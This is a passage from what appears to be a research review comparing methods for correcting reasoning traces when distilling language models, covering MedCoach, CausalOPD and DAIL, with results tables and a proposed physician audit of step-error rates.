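MedCoach beat ordinary copying by 2.5 points on average, and about two thirds of that gain came from MedQA. On MedMCQA, the full method did slightly worse than copying. On the medical part of MMLU-Pro, adding facts from the graph lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 64.6%. Splitting the traces into sub-questions first was essential, since a student trained on traces that the coach rewrote without this step averaged only 59.2%.

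Li and colleagues describe the graph as a way to reduce factual errors, but they measured only final answers and did not count false steps in the corrected traces or in the student model's own traces.

The graph may also miss many important errors. Its links between proteins and diseases record only an association, so a link between ferritin and an inflammatory disease would not show whether ferritin rises or falls. That information would have to come from the coach. The coach can also add claims that are not in the graph. In one example, the graph lists a "synergistic interaction" between norepinephrine and sotalol, a heart drug, without specifying an effect. The coach turned this into a warning about dangerous heart rhythms.

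The coach's rewriting instructions also include correcting "excessive uncertainty". In another example, the coach turned the teacher's informal but correct remark that mites do not transmit malaria into a firm denial. Removing a hedge is harmless when the statement is true. But in the medical audit by Jiang and colleagues, hedged steps were more often false than unhedged ones, so a coach that removes the hedge and leaves the error would remove a useful warning.

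### CausalOPD and the first wrong step

MedCoach corrects the teacher's text, while *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) has a teacher correct the student's traces. *CausalOPD* trained separate Qwen3-8B students to find faults in air-handling equipment, diagnose respiratory diseases and judge insider-trading cases.

Each step must follow a fixed form that lists its stage (evidence, mechanism or conclusion), the observations it uses, the rule it applies and the resulting decision. The teacher, the much larger Qwen3.7-max, has access to the right conclusion and a set of rules for the field. It marks each step as verified or violated, or as unresolved if the rules or evidence do not settle the matter.

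Suppose the rules include "inflammation raises ferritin". In the anaemia trace, the teacher would verify steps 1 and 2 and mark step 3 as violated. Training would then keep the first two steps and work on the rest. The student first imitates repaired continuations that pass the teacher's checks, then tries out its own through reinforcement learning. The reward is

R = R_repair + λ₁ R_consistency + λ₂ R_conclusion + λ₃ R_completeness

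R_repair depends on whether the new step fixes the mistake. R_consistency is the average score of the steps in the continuation, where a verified step scores +1, an unresolved step 0 and a violated step −1. A continuation with three verified steps and one unresolved step gets 0.75. The other two terms reward a good conclusion and a complete trace, and the λs are weights.

If the rules did not cover ferritin, step 3 would be unresolved and the student would get no correction for it. The method also excludes traces with an unresolved step before the first violation, because it keeps the steps before the violation and the unresolved one might be false.

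Training starts with mistakes about evidence, then moves on to mistakes about mechanisms and finally conclusions. The student writes new traces in every round, so the teacher corrects the student's current mistakes. A path counts as correct in the next table only if every step is verified.

| Training | Right conclusions, three fields | Correct paths, three fields | Right diagnoses | Correct diagnostic paths |
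|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 20.5% |
| Imitating teacher traces | 68.2% | 52.6% | 68.2% | 49.4% |
| Rewarding conclusions only | 70.5% | 48.1% | 72.1% | 44.9% |
| Imitating corrected student traces | 72.9% | 59.7% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Rewarding steps in whole traces | 77.1% | 64.4% | 78.8% | 53.9% |
| CausalOPD | 88.6% | 83.2% | 81.6% | 74.0% |

Rewarding only conclusions produced more correct conclusions than imitating the teacher, but fewer correct reasoning paths. In diagnosis, CausalOPD beat rewards for whole traces by less than three points on answers but by 20 points on reasoning paths. Among correct conclusions in all three fields, 4.4% had a confirmed false step with CausalOPD, compared with 19.1% with imitation of teacher traces.

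When the teacher worked without the explicit rules, the share of correct paths fell from 83.2% to 60.7%. So the method still needs someone to collect and maintain reliable rules, which may take specialists a lot of time in a broad field.

### How CausalOPD's paths were checked

Zhang and colleagues had a model score each test path by comparing it with a separate reference chain, not with the training rules. Professionals had corrected and validated the chains for equipment faults. The legal chains came from reasoning supplied with the benchmark, and the clinical chains came from benchmark records of patients' findings and diagnoses.

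Three people then judged 150 test traces per field without knowing which method had produced them. They agreed with the model on 90.8% to 92.4% of the paths and ranked the training methods in the same order. This is much better evidence about the reasoning than LegalDrill or MedCoach provides, though its value in medicine depends on whether the raters knew enough medicine to recognise a false claim.

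The clinical task is also unusually easy to check. It covers 18 diseases, and the training rules settled about 98% of the steps. The fixed form allows few remarks like the one about ferritin. A student that explains a difficult case in ordinary prose can make many claims that no rule covers, so its error rate could be much higher than these results suggest.

### DAIL and the gaps in expert solutions

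Models learn badly from solutions written by human experts. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, found that training directly on experts' mathematical solutions made a model worse. Experts skip steps that human readers can fill in. One solution in the paper, for example, treats an angle as acute without proving it. Experts also leave out the false starts and corrections that a reasoning model relies on, so a model trained on their solutions learns to skip work it still needs to do.

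DAIL (Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning) has the student model rewrite the expert's solution in its own way. A copy of the student receives the solution and writes out the reasoning in detail, without referring to the solution. In the geometry example, the rewritten trace proves that the angle is acute.

Reasoning models tended to mention the expert's solution anyway, so Mendes and colleagues had two copies of the model write together, with only one seeing the solution. The copy without the solution proposes each token. If the other copy gives that token a probability of at least 0.8, the token stays. Otherwise, the copy with the solution chooses the token. Most of the text therefore sounds like the student model, while the expert's solution still guides the reasoning.

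A copy that knows the solution can still force its way to the next result without a good reason. To discourage this, the researchers created another copy that sees only the intermediate results and the final answer, if there is one, with none of the expert's reasoning. It tends to jump from one result to the next. The training loss adds up, over all tokens,

KL(student ‖ copy with solution) − 0.1 × KL(student ‖ copy with results only)

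KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 when they are identical. The loss trains the student to match the copy with the full solution and, more weakly, to differ from the copy with only the results. Suppose the next word can either begin a justification or jump to a result. The copy with the full solution gives each option a probability of 50%, while the copy with only the results gives them 10% and 90%. The loss is then lowest if the student begins a justification 56% of the time.

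### Fewer than 700 solutions

DAIL needs very few solutions. One training set had 417 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in 32 attempts, with solutions from an online mathematics community. The other had 669 Olympiad proof problems, with solutions from a coach of the US team. The solutions in both sets already existed. Mendes and colleagues cite an estimate that new solutions to very hard problems could cost more than $1,000 each, so 669 of them might cost $669,000 or more.

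The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B found a right answer after training on the 417 problems.

| Test | One attempt, before and after | 128 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8%, 8.8% | 51.7%, 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1%, 4.3% | 41.0%, 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8%, 6.4% | 33.5%, 37.8% |

The student became more likely to find the right answer at least once in 128 attempts, but its single attempts were no better overall. The improvement helps when a computer can recognise the right answer, but a doctor given 128 proposed diagnoses would still have to choose one.

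The contrastive part of the loss added little on BeyondAIME. With 128 attempts, the student solved 46 of the 100 problems with it and 44 without it. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not benefit from DAIL on that test.

The researchers also tried the method on health questions. They trained on 1,529 examples from HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and gave the informed copy an expert answer and the grading criteria. The overall score on harder questions stayed at 0.16 out of 1. Accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.32, while instruction following fell from 0.63 to 0.57. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers as a whole, not their reasoning steps.

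Nobody checked the steps in the mathematical traces either. The student did worse than models trained with other methods on the training problems but better on new ones, and Mendes and colleagues infer from this that it learned fewer shortcuts. The results fit that explanation, but directly counting unjustified steps would give much stronger evidence.

### Who measured the steps?

| Method | Source of the corrections | Check on the trained student's reasoning |
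|---|---|---|
| LegalDrill | A teacher that knows the answer | One verdict per trace from a small model |
| MedCoach | A coach with a knowledge graph | None |
| CausalOPD | A teacher with rules and the right conclusion | A model with reference chains, and people on a sample |
| DAIL | A copy of the student with an expert's solution | None for steps |

Only CausalOPD had people check the trained student model's reasoning. The other three methods may also have reduced false steps, but better answers alone don't show that they did.

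Several of these methods are open to doubt because they let a model see the answer before it writes the reasoning. LegalDrill does so for every training pair. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a related method, ReDiST, in which the teacher revises the student's drafts against evidence and sees the right answer when a draft's answer is wrong. In the audit by Jiang and colleagues, traces written with the answer in view seemed to do far more harm than their small number would suggest. DAIL's contrastive loss is meant to counter this danger. CausalOPD's teacher drafts its traces without the answer, but revises them after feedback from an evaluator that has it. MedCoach does not use the answer key.

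Correcting the teacher's traces may also address the smaller part of the problem. The two clinical experts in that audit found step-error rates of 4.4% and 8.3% in the teacher's traces. In the student's traces, the error rates they found rose from 22.8% and 23.7% before training to 35.8% and 36.6% after it. Even perfect teacher traces might leave many of the student's errors in place, because the student had added most of them itself. This favours methods that correct what the student writes, as CausalOPD does.

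### An audit before and after training

To test whether correction helps, a developer could have specialists compare the untrained student, a student trained on ordinary teacher traces and a student trained on the corrected ones. All three should answer the same questions, and the specialists should not know which student wrote each step. Without the student trained on ordinary traces, the developer could not tell whether a change came from the corrections or from the training itself.

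Suppose two physicians each label 300 steps from each student, at most one from any trace. At one minute per step and $150 an hour, this would take 30 hours and cost $4,500. If 36% of the steps were false after ordinary training and 23% after training on corrected traces, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 7 percentage points either way. A sample of this size could detect a large benefit, but not one of two or three points.

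Such an audit could change the interpretation of MedCoach's 2.5-point gain in accuracy, because the published accuracy figures are compatible with a step-error rate of either 23% or 35%. If the rate were 23%, the corrections would have undone roughly all the harm that Jiang and colleagues found. The student would give slightly better answers at 35% too, but would explain them no more reliably.

The physicians should also label complete traces for a few dozen questions that all three students answered correctly. A student can lower its step-error rate by writing vague statements or leaving out difficult comparisons, so the physicians should count the useful, true steps in each trace as well as the false ones.

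Physicians could test the corrections on a separate sample by comparing 200 passages before and after the coach rewrote them, to see which errors it had removed and which it had introduced. At the error rates that the clinical experts found for the teacher, only about 9 to 17 of the original passages would be false, so it would make sense for the physicians to read mainly passages whose medical meaning the coach had changed, along with a small random sample of the others.
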